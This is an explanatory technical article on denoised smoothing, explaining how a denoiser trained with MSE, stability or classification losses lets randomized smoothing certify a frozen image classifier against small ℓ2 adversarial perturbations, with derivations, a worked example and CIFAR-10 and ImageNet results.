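# How to train a denoiser that makes a fixed image classifier certifiably robust

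## Why does an ordinary pretrained classifier need a denoiser before it can be certified?

Denoised smoothing gives an existing image classifier a mathematical guarantee against small adversarial changes to its input, without changing the classifier's weights. The defender adds a denoiser, a second neural network that takes a noisy image and returns an image of the same size for the classifier to read. Randomized smoothing then runs many noisy copies of the input through both networks and returns the most common answer. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. Only the denoiser is trained, and the main design question is whether to train it for accurate pixels, agreement with the classifier's own prediction, or agreement with the true label.

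An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. An attacker can find such an alteration for almost any image that an ordinary neural network classifies correctly.

Many defenses stopped the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Certified defenses try to avoid this cycle by proving, for a given input, that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Until about 2019, the available methods worked only on networks much smaller than those used for realistic photographs. Randomized smoothing was the first certified defense to scale to ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

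### How randomized smoothing produces a guarantee

Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Add to every value an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Classify the noisy result with the classifier f and write down the answer. Repeat many times with fresh noise. The class that turns up most often is the answer of the smoothed classifier g:

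g(x) = argmax_c P[f(x + δ) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here "argmax_c" means the class c with the highest probability. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so the fraction of copies the classifier assigns to each class can change only a little. If the most common class has a large enough lead, it remains the most common.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned this into an exact statement in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improving on looser guarantees by two earlier groups. They measured the size of an alteration by its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Let pA be the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy of x, and pB the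 probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier's answer is constant for every alteration with an ℓ2 distance below the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and f returns class A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. An attacker then shifts x by δ, which has length ‖δ‖. Among all functions that return A with probability pA around x, the one whose share of A drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in hypothesis testing. After the shift, that function's share of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays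 above one half, so the majority answer stays A, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.90, a shift of length 0.1 can lower the share of A from 90% to 81% at worst. At a length of 0.32 the worst case reaches 50%, so the certified radius is 0.32. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at the same σ requires Φ⁻¹(pA) = 2, or a pA of about 0.977. Doubling σ to 0.5 lowers the required pA to about 0.84, but the classifier then has to reach that on much noisier images.

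Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any shift longer than R, there is some classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer changes. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f, although the true safe distance for a particular network may well be larger than R.

### CERTIFY, and the ceiling on the radius

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has become the usual one, and Salman and colleagues use it unchanged.

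1. Draw a small number n₀ of noisy copies (they used 100), classify them, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the leading class.
2. Draw a much larger number n of fresh copies (they used 100,000) and count how many of them, k, fall into the guessed class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on pA). Otherwise abstain, which means returning no answer.

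The formula in step 4 is simpler than the theorem's because CERTIFY assumes the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues found that this loosens the bound only slightly, since the remaining answers tend to fall in a single class. Step 1 uses a separate batch because choosing the top class and estimating its probability from the same samples would bias the estimate upward.

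The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for proportions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. In the example above, if 9,000 of 10,000 copies fall into the leading class, the bound is about 0.890 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.31, close to the ideal 0.32. With 90 of 100 copies, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.19, although the observed share is the same.

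Even perfect agreement does not certify an unlimited radius. When all n samples fall into one class, the bound becomes α^(1/n), which stays short of 1, and so the radius has a ceiling of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25 the ceiling rises slowly:

| Samples n | Lower bound on pA if all agree | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
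| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

A thousand times more computation raises the ceiling on the certified radius by a factor of about two and a half. The ceiling is also proportional to σ, so more noise raises it too, but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of test images at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, but none at radius 2.0, because the ceiling for 100,000 samples at that noise level is 1.91. With σ = 1.0 they certified 19% at radius 2.0, but accuracy on unattacked images was 44%, compared with 57% at σ = 0.5.

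Sampling also takes up most of the computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, so they certified a subsample of 500. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 ImageNet test images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Salman and colleagues cut n to 10,000 in most of their experiments, and to 100 on commercial vision services that charged per query. Their radii are therefore somewhat smaller than they would have been with more samples. Researchers are still studying how much a smaller n reduces the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximation for this reduction to apply smoothing to larger models.

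The usual summary of such results is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is its standard accuracy on unattacked images. Abstentions count as failures, as do wrong answers, whatever their radius.

### What happens without a denoiser

The theorem holds for any classifier, so a defender could apply CERTIFY directly to an ordinary pretrained network. The certificates would be valid but nearly useless, because the radius depends on pA, and an ordinary network does badly on very noisy images.

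The noise that smoothing uses is far larger than the alterations it protects against. A 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.25 a noisy copy typically lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 97 from the original. That is nearly two hundred times the radius of 0.5 that one might hope to certify. Cohen and colleagues point out that in so many dimensions the noisy images and the natural ones practically never overlap. Standard training uses only clean images, so it does not teach a network to classify noisy ones correctly. *DE-CROP* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022), a follow-up on training denoisers from few images, describes two ways an off-the-shelf classifier can fail under noise. Its most common answer may be wrong, or it may be right but given for too few of the noisy copies to produce a good certificate.

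Salman and colleagues measured how bad this is. They ran CERTIFY on standard networks with nothing in front of them, the "no denoiser" baseline, and compared the results with Gaussian-trained classifiers, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by training a network from scratch on images with added noise. The networks are ResNets, a common family of image classifiers whose number counts the layers. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. The figures are certified accuracies, each for the best noise level at that radius:

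| Network and dataset | No denoiser, radius 0.25 | No denoiser, radius 0.5 | Gaussian-trained, radius 0.25 | Gaussian-trained, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 7% | 3% | 59% | 45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 18% | 1% | 47% | 36% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 26% | 2% | 50% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32% | 4% | 62% | 52% |

On CIFAR-10 the baseline's standard accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The ImageNet networks do better at the smaller radius, where the smoothed ResNet-50 has a standard accuracy of 49%. At radius 0.5 the standard accuracy is only 12%, and from radius 1.0 upwards the certified accuracy is zero. The difference between the datasets probably comes from image size. Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger image can take more noise per pixel before its content disappears.

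The Gaussian-trained column is the practical upper reference for any method that leaves the classifier unchanged, because a defender who can retrain the whole network has more freedom. It is not a mathematical limit. The exact values vary a little between papers, so comparisons are safest within one table. At radius 0.5, Cohen et al. report certified accuracy of 49% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 43% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

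Retraining the classifier with noise would solve the problem, and it remains a strong option where it is possible. Salman and colleagues had two situations in mind where it is impractical or impossible. A company that sells an image classification service may not want to train, validate and maintain a second, robust model alongside its ordinary one. A customer who wants robust answers from the service can't retrain the model because they have no access to the model itself.

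### Denoise, classify, vote

Their solution is to bring the noisy images back to something the frozen classifier can handle. Writing D for the denoiser, the smoothed classifier becomes

g(x) = argmax_c P[f(D(x + δ)) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The order of operations matters. The defender makes noisy copies of the input, denoises each one separately, classifies each denoised copy with the frozen classifier, and takes the most common answer. CERTIFY runs as before, except that it denoises each noisy copy before classifying it. Later work has kept this definition, including *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which uses a much more powerful denoiser.

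The guarantee carries over to the denoiser followed by the classifier with no new proof, because Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function" from images to classes. The theorem holds even if the denoiser removes noise badly or not at all.

Suppose D returns the same blank grey image whatever its input. The frozen classifier then gives the same class every time, pA is 1, and CERTIFY with 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25 reports the maximum radius of 0.80 for every image. These certificates are all true, because no alteration to the image can change the answer. But the answer is wrong for nine out of ten CIFAR-10 images, so the certified accuracy is 10%. If D instead returns unpredictable rubbish, the answers scatter over many classes, the lower bound on pA stays under one half, and CERTIFY abstains. Training the denoiser thus affects how large the radius is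 and whether the certified answer is right, but it cannot make the certificates unsound.

The denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows exactly. Earlier defenses that cleaned up an image before classifying it tried to remove the attacker's alteration, which is hard to find and may take a form that nobody has anticipated. Lecuyer and colleagues, who proved the first guarantee for smoothing in 2018, had already put a denoising network in front of a classifier, but they fine-tuned the classifier afterwards and used the denoiser mainly to save training time. Salman and colleagues kept the classifier frozen, and their best denoisers raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, still well short of the 52% reached by a ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise.

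### The attacker who knows the denoiser

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), was sceptical of the method because stronger attacks had broken so many image-cleaning defenses. The reviewer demanded that the paper show the method to be secure "even when the attacker has access to the denoiser". This is the right thing to ask of a defense without a proof, since attackers who know the cleaning step can usually alter an image so that the change survives it.

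A certificate covers every alteration shorter than R, whether the attacker found it by chance or by computing gradients through both networks with full knowledge of their weights and of σ. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the authors correctly told a reviewer who thought otherwise that the attacker's access to the denoiser makes no difference, because the guarantee comes from randomized smoothing of the whole pipeline and does not depend on removing adversarial noise. However, the attacker must not know the random noise draws in advance, because the probability in the guarantee is taken over those draws.

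Certifying the pipeline does not make the frozen classifier f itself more robust. Anyone who can send images directly to f, bypassing the denoiser and the vote, can attack it as easily as before.

Each input's certificate holds with probability 1 − α, so at α = 0.001 up to ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could, on average, receive a false one. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct certified accuracy for these errors and find the correction negligible.

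The restriction to ℓ2 distance is more serious. NeurIPS's meta-review, which recommended acceptance, lists the reliance on a specific norm as one of the reviewers' two main concerns. Changing every value in an ImageNet image by one brightness level out of 255 is invisible to a person, yet it moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. A certificate with radius 0.5 does not cover that change, and it covers a small rotation or a sticker on the object only if the resulting pixel change is tiny. Salman and colleagues reply that smoothing with other kinds of noise gives guarantees for other norms, and that one would then train the denoiser on that noise. One reviewer thought that needing a separate denoiser for each kind of noise would limit the method in practice.

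An attacker can also make the system refuse to answer. Drawing 100,000 samples for each image is too slow for daily use, so Cohen and colleagues give a faster routine, PREDICT, which takes perhaps 100 samples and abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead. An attacker who knows the networks can look for an alteration just inside the certified radius that lowers the leading class's probability under noise to barely more than half. The smoothed classifier's true answer is then unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but PREDICT will often abstain. Even without an attack, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.25 with 100 samples, and on 1% with 10,000.

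Finally, the theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can produce false certificates. In their simplest example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point even though an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed on images with ordinary discrete pixel values, and its certificates were very similar to the uncorrected ones for the image classifiers they tested.

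## What does each training loss ask the denoiser to do?

Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce a loss, averaged over many images and many draws of noise. The certificate is valid for any denoiser, so the defender can choose whichever loss gives the best certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues used three losses. The MSE loss compares the denoised image with the clean one, pixel by pixel. The stability loss (STAB) passes the denoised image through the frozen classifier and compares the output with the classifier's prediction on the clean image. The classification loss (CLF) compares that output with the true label.

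### The three formulas

Let D_θ be a denoiser with weights θ, x a clean training image with true label y, and δ Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The frozen classifier computes a probability for every class, written F(·), and its answer f(·) is the class with the highest probability. The losses are then

L_MSE = E ‖D_θ(x + δ) − x‖²

L_STAB = E CE(F(D_θ(x + δ)), f(x))

L_CLF = E CE(F(D_θ(x + δ)), y)

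E is the average over training images and noise draws. The MSE formula sums the squared pixel differences instead of averaging them, which multiplies the loss by a constant, so the best denoiser is unchanged. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. When the target is a single class c, it equals −ln F_c, where F_c is the probability the classifier gives to c. The loss is 0.11 if F_c is 0.9, and 2.30 if F_c is 0.1.

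STAB and CLF use the classifier's probabilities F on the denoised image because the predicted class f can't be used to train the denoiser by gradient descent. Almost every tiny change to the image leaves f the same, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Cross-entropy also gives a bound on the certified radius. Whenever the classifier picks a class other than c, the probability it gives c is at most one half, so the loss on that noisy copy is at least ln 2, about 0.693. If the stability loss averages L over the noisy copies of one image, at most a share L/0.693 of those copies can get a label other than f(x). An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees that pA, the share of copies in the leading class, is at least 0.855. At σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of at least 0.26, before the allowance for sampling error. The MSE loss gives no such bound unless we also know how strongly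 the classifier reacts to small pixel errors.

### One training step

In practice each step handles a batch of images, but one image is enough to show the procedure. With the MSE loss:

1. Take a clean image x from the training set.
2. Draw noise δ and add it to x.
3. Run the noisy image through the denoiser to get the denoised image z = D_θ(x + δ).
4. Compute the squared difference between z and x.
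5. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The classifier plays no part in any of this. With the stability loss it appears twice:

1. Take a clean image x, run it through the frozen classifier and record the predicted label f(x).
2. Add noise to x and denoise the result to get z.
3. Run z through the frozen classifier to get the probabilities F(z).
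4. Compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that F(z) gives to f(x).
5. Work backwards through the classifier's layers to find how the loss depends on each pixel of z, then continue backwards through the denoiser to find how it depends on θ.
6. Update θ and leave the classifier's weights alone.

A CLF step is the same with y in place of f(x), so the defender can skip the classifier's pass over the clean image.

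Gradients still pass through the frozen classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the denoiser's weights θ is the product of (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ and ∂L/∂z. The first factor describes how the weights affect the denoised image z and is the same for every loss, so the losses differ only in the second. For the MSE loss, the second factor is 2(z − x), so every pixel moves towards its clean value in proportion to its error. For STAB, it is the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel. A pixel that doesn't affect the classifier's output therefore receives no correction, however large its error, while a nearly correct pixel can receive a large one.

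The defender changes the denoiser's weights to lower the classifier's loss, using the same kind of gradient that an attacker computes to turn a single image into an adversarial example by raising the loss.

The three losses need different things from the defender:

| Loss | Training images | Target | Needed from the frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Clean, unlabelled | The clean image | Nothing |
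| STAB | Clean, unlabelled | The classifier's predicted label | Its predictions on clean images; its probabilities and gradients on denoised ones |
| CLF | Clean, labelled | The true label | Its probabilities and gradients on denoised images |

Salman and colleagues define the stability loss on a labelled dataset, but the formula doesn't use the true labels, so a defender could train on any collection of suitable photographs. Training also requires the classifier's gradients, which are harder to obtain. A customer of a commercial vision service can't get them, so for that case Salman and colleagues take gradients from a surrogate model.

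STAB and CLF have different targets only for images that the frozen classifier gets wrong even without noise. For these images, STAB trains the denoiser to preserve the mistake, and a certificate will usually guarantee a wrong label. CLF trains the denoiser to alter the image so that the classifier gets it right. If the defender trains the denoiser on the classifier's own training images, the two losses have almost identical targets, because a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies nearly all of those images correctly.

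### Pixels first, then predictions

STAB+MSE uses two losses in sequence, although its name suggests a weighted sum. The defender first trains a denoiser with the MSE loss alone, then continues training the same weights with the stability loss alone. Salman and colleagues took the idea from the common practice of pretraining a network on one task and fine-tuning it on another.

The order probably helps because an untrained denoiser outputs images that the classifier cannot interpret, so the classifier's gradients are a poor guide at the start. After MSE training the images are recognisable, and the stability loss only has to adjust them. The training records fit this explanation. They are for DnCNN, a widely used convolutional denoising network, and one epoch is one pass through the training set:

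| Dataset and objective | Epochs | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSE | 90 | 0.8 hours on one GPU |
| CIFAR-10, STAB+MSE | 20 more | 0.3 hours more |
| CIFAR-10, STAB from scratch | 600 | 9.8 hours |
| ImageNet, MSE | 5 | 8.8 hours on four GPUs |
| ImageNet, STAB+MSE | 20 more | 36 to 42 hours more |

Training from scratch with STAB was also harder to tune. Salman and colleagues got significantly better results by training with Adam for 50 epochs and then switching to stochastic gradient descent than by using either optimizer alone. They did not train from scratch with STAB on ImageNet because it required too much computation. Most of that computation comes from the number of epochs. An ImageNet epoch took 6,320 seconds with the MSE loss and 7,620 seconds with gradients passing through a ResNet-50, only about a fifth longer.

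In the fine-tuning phase, nothing in the loss keeps the output close to the clean image. A small learning rate limits how far the denoiser drifts by keeping each weight update small. Salman and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than in the MSE phase on CIFAR-10, and 10 times smaller on ImageNet.

Whichever loss they used, they trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ and certified at the same σ. On CIFAR-10 the levels were 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best reconstruction of a noisy image depends on how much noise was added, so a defender who wants certificates at several noise levels repeats the whole procedure for each.

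### The best reconstruction is an average

Many different clean images could have produced any given noisy one. The denoiser has to return a single image, and under the MSE loss the best choice is the average of all the candidates, weighted by how probable each one is. Statisticians call this the posterior mean. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, give the standard proof. Fix the noisy image and let z be the denoiser's output. The expected squared error is

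E‖z − x‖² = ‖z‖² − 2zᵀE[x] + E‖x‖²

where the averages run over the clean images x that could lie behind this noisy one. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = E[x]. The same algebra shows what any other answer costs, since an output at distance d from the average has an expected squared error exactly d² higher.

The MSE-optimal denoiser depends only on the distribution of clean images and on σ, so one such denoiser could in principle serve every classifier, but it cannot account for where a particular classifier makes mistakes.

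The average of several natural images need not look like a natural image. Milanfar and Delbracio note that averaging blurs the result and loses detail, particularly when there is a lot of noise. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) shows this with images made of 100 small handwritten digits, some of them replaced by blanks. The original digits are nearly pure black and white, but the MSE-optimal reconstructions are blurry and no longer have the same statistics. An ordinary classifier is trained only on sharp images, so its training may not have determined how it classifies a blurred average. With little noise the problem mostly disappears, because only one clean image is a plausible source and the average is close to it.

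### A constructed example in one dimension

An invented example shows how the average can lead to the wrong label. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* uses the same kind of set-up, a clean value of −1, 0 or +1 plus Gaussian noise, to show that the average can fall anywhere between −1 and +1. The example here adds classes, a classifier and probabilities.

Suppose an "image" is a single number. Its clean value is −1 or +1, with probability 0.45 each, or 0, with probability 0.10. The values −1 and +1 belong to class A, and 0 belongs to class B. The frozen classifier outputs A when the absolute value of its input exceeds 0.5 and B otherwise, so it classifies all three clean values correctly. The noise level is σ = 1.

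When the noisy value is exactly 0, the Gaussian density is 0.242 at a distance of 1 and 0.399 at a distance of 0. Class A therefore has a weight of 0.90 × 0.242 = 0.218 and class B a weight of 0.10 × 0.399 = 0.040, so the probability of A is 0.218/(0.218 + 0.040) = 0.845. But the MSE-optimal denoiser outputs the average, which is 0 because −1 and +1 are equally likely, and the classifier labels 0 as B.

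A denoiser that returned +1 here would give the more probable label but have a higher expected squared error. Returning 0 has an expected squared error of 0.845, because the clean value is one unit from 0 with probability 0.845. Returning +1 increases the expected error by 1, to 1.845, because +1 is one unit from the average.

The same thing happens over a wide range of noisy values:

| Noisy value | Probability of class A | Average of the clean values | Classifier's label for the average |
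|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 | 0 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.851 | 0.25 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.866 | 0.47 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.894 | 0.68 | A |
| 2.0 | 0.954 | 0.92 | A |

Class A is the better guess for every noisy value, including those not shown. The average crosses 0.5 only when the noisy value passes 0.655 in either direction.

For the clean value +1, the classifier outputs A after MSE-optimal denoising whenever the noisy copy is above 0.655 or below −0.655. This has probability pA = 0.684, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.684) = 0.48. If the denoiser instead returns +1 for positive noisy values and −1 for negative ones, the classifier always outputs A, so pA is 1 and the certified radius is limited only by sampling. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 0% with the MSE-optimal denoiser and 90% with this one, even though the average squared error rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

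However, the classifier never recognises class B. Even at the clean value 0, it labels every noisy copy A, and the smoothed classifier certifies this wrong label at the largest possible radius. With the MSE-optimal denoiser, 48.7% of these noisy copies get the correct label B, but B still narrowly loses the majority vote. Never predicting B therefore doesn't reduce the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy in this example, but the 90% figure shouldn't reassure a defender who cares about a rare class.

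At σ = 0.25, the conflict vanishes because the MSE-optimal denoiser leads to the more probable label practically everywhere. The noisy value 0.6, which gave an average of 0.47 and the label B at σ = 1, now gives an average of 0.96 and the label A. The smoothed classifier labels all three clean values correctly, with a radius of 0.59 at ±1 and 0.31 at 0. Since the same noisy value can require different outputs at different noise levels, a single denoiser needs information about the noise level to work at all of them.

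The example is deliberately unfavorable to the MSE loss, because it puts class B exactly halfway between the two values of class A. The average of many plausible photographs of a dog is more likely to be a blurred dog than a clear picture of something else. But the conflict also arises more generally. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that when degraded signals are restored, distortion, unnaturalness and the error rate of a given classifier cannot all reach their minimum at once. Experiments are needed to measure how much the conflict lowers certified accuracy on real images.

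### Images made for the classifier

The stability loss has a different optimum. For a given noisy image, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when F(z) matches the probabilities of the possible labels f(x) given that image. At the noisy value 0 in the example, the ideal output is any number that the classifier labels A with probability 0.845. If the classifier's probabilities vary smoothly enough for such a number to exist, the label will be A, since 0.845 is above one half. That number doesn't have to be near any clean value.

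Denoisers trained this way on photographs produce odd images. In an example from Salman and colleagues at σ = 1.0, a STAB+MSE denoiser reconstructs an elephant with strange artifacts, while the MSE denoiser gives a more natural result. The denoiser can in effect infer the likely label from the noisy image and then output whatever image makes the classifier predict that label. Certification doesn't require the image to look natural, but a defender who also wants to show the denoised image to people would need a different loss.

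Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) had already measured something similar in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, using adversarial perturbations instead of Gaussian noise. They compared the perturbation the attacker added with the one the denoiser removed. Their pixel-trained denoiser removed only part of the attacker's perturbation. The one trained on the classifier's output overshot and left more total pixel error than before denoising, yet the classifier was far more accurate on its images. They concluded that this denoiser was partly adding helpful changes of its own, and described it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

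They also found that pixel error can be misleading when comparing two denoisers trained with a pixel loss. On one set of strongly altered ImageNet images, a U-Net (a network with shortcuts that preserve fine detail) had an average pixel error of 0.016, against 0.036 for a simpler autoencoder. But the classifier got 13.8% of the images right after the U-Net denoised them, compared with 36.7% after the autoencoder did and 14.4% with no denoiser.

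Liao and colleagues' explanation was that the small errors a denoiser leaves grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. This supports training through the classifier, but it applies only partly to denoised smoothing, because their denoisers were meant to remove perturbations designed to grow in that way. The same measurements showed much less growth for Gaussian noise. For Gaussian denoising, the posterior-mean argument is the better reason to expect that the MSE loss is not ideal.

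### Where the losses came from

Liao and colleagues' method is the closest forerunner of denoised smoothing. They kept a pretrained Inception v3 classifier fixed, put a denoiser in front of it and compared four losses. Three of them correspond closely to the MSE, stability and classification losses. The pixel loss was the sum of absolute differences between the denoised and clean images. Another was the sum of absolute differences between the classifier's logits (the raw scores before it converts them to probabilities) on the two images. A third used the true label. The remaining loss compared the activations of the classifier's last convolutional layer, which Salman and colleagues did not carry over. On strongly altered images made by attacking networks that included Inception v3, the results were:

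| Training loss | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Pixels | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| Last convolutional layer | 67.4% | 76.1% |
| Logits | 69.2% | 76.2% |
| True label | 73.2% | 74.9% |

A team using the method won a 2017 competition on defenses against adversarial images, ahead of 106 others. But the attacks in these tests did not account for the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports that attacking the denoiser and the classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. The high figures in the table therefore measure how well a denoiser trained with each loss removed a known kind of alteration, not how secure it is against an attacker who adapts.

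Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser through a fixed classifier on 210,000 images altered by particular attacks, so the denoiser depended on what those attacks looked like. Salman and colleagues also trained a denoiser through a fixed classifier, but used Gaussian noise instead.

The stability loss takes its name from Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. Their concern was accidental distortion. In one example, the classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although a person could not tell the frames apart. They added a second term to the classifier's ordinary training loss L₀:

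L = L₀(x) + α L_stability(x, x′), with L_stability = −Σ_j P(j | x) ln P(j | x′)

Here x′ is x plus Gaussian noise, P(j | x) is the probability the network gives to class j, and α sets the weight of the added term. L₀ keeps the network accurate on clean images, while the added term brings its outputs on x and x′ together. Zheng and colleagues left the noisy images out of L₀ because training on them directly hurt performance. In an image-ranking task, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with noise of σ = 0.2.

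Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied the same loss to smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. Their guarantee was one of the two looser ones that Cohen and colleagues' formula improved on. They noted that the guarantee comes from the noise at test time, and that stability training only enlarges the certified radius.

Both groups updated the classifier's own weights. Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser instead, which lets them drop L₀. When the classifier's weights can change, L₀ prevents a useless solution in which the network gives every image the same class with full confidence and so has a stability loss of zero. With a frozen classifier, the targets f(x) are fixed and differ from image to image, so the denoiser cannot lower its loss to zero by making every image look alike. Salman and colleagues also replaced the classifier's full set of probabilities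 on the clean image with its single predicted label. An image classified with low confidence therefore has the same kind of target as one classified with high confidence.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, 2018) trained a small denoising autoencoder only to reproduce its input, with noise added after its first layer. They then froze its weights and fine-tuned the pretrained Inception v3 behind it for 20,000 steps. A reconstruction loss was enough because the classifier adapted to the autoencoder's imperfect images. When the classifier is frozen, only the denoiser can adapt, so it must learn to produce images that the classifier already handles well.

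## With full access to the classifier, which loss gives the highest certified accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got their highest certified accuracy with the stability loss (STAB), and it was close to that of a classifier trained on images with Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, where they didn't train with STAB from scratch, STAB+MSE gave their best denoisers, but certified accuracy was far lower than with the Gaussian-trained classifier. The defender has full (white-box) access in both cases and can compute gradients through the frozen classifier, but doesn't change its weights.

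### The experiments

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried three denoisers in front of a frozen ResNet-110: DnCNN, DnCNN with wider layers, and MemNet, another image restoration network. For ImageNet, they used only DnCNN, in front of PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They chose these denoisers because they were common, and thought a better one might improve the results.

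They certified with 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001.

The names can confuse readers looking up the figures, because *Black-box Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the paper, used "white-box smoothing" for the Gaussian-trained classifier and "full access" for the setting described here. The figures in the main tables are the same in both versions.

### CIFAR-10: close to the Gaussian-trained classifier

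At σ = 0.25, STAB gave higher certified accuracy than both MSE and STAB+MSE, and all three were far better than no denoiser. Salman and colleagues describe the STAB results as similar to those of the Gaussian-trained classifier. Their summary table gives the best full-access result at each radius. All figures are percentages, with standard accuracy in brackets:

| Radius | Denoiser and frozen ResNet-110 | Gaussian-trained ResNet-110 |
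|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 (72) | 59 (77) |
| 0.5 | 41 (62) | 45 (77) |
| 0.75 | 28 (62) | 31 (65) |
| 1.0 | 19 (44) | 21 (65) |
| 1.25 | 16 (42) | 18 (45) |
| 1.5 | 13 (44) | 13 (45) |

The gap in certified accuracy never exceeds four points. Without a denoiser, the same frozen classifier had zero certified accuracy at radii of 0.75 and above.

The two methods tie at radius 1.5, but both score only three points above the 10% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. The comparison is more informative at small radii, where both are far above 10%.

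Standard accuracy also drops, from more than 90% for an ordinary ResNet-110 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 72% for the best pipeline at radius 0.25 and 44% for the best at radius 1.0. Most of this loss comes from smoothing itself, since the Gaussian-trained classifier also drops, to 77% and 65% respectively.

STAB's advantage over STAB+MSE may come as much from longer training through the classifier as from its random starting point. The STAB denoiser received gradients from the classifier for 600 epochs, while the STAB+MSE denoiser received them for only 20, after 90 epochs of MSE training. Those 20 epochs weren't enough to get the full benefit of the stability loss on CIFAR-10. A longer fine-tuning phase, or a larger learning rate during it, might have closed the gap.

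### How much a difference of a few points means

Each entry in the summary table is the best result over noise levels, denoiser architectures and training settings, so neighbouring entries may describe different models. For example, standard accuracy is 44%, 42% and 44% at the last three radii, so the result at 1.25 comes from a different denoiser than the results on either side. A defender has to choose one noise level before deployment, and no single denoiser in the table reaches both 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 13% at radius 1.5.

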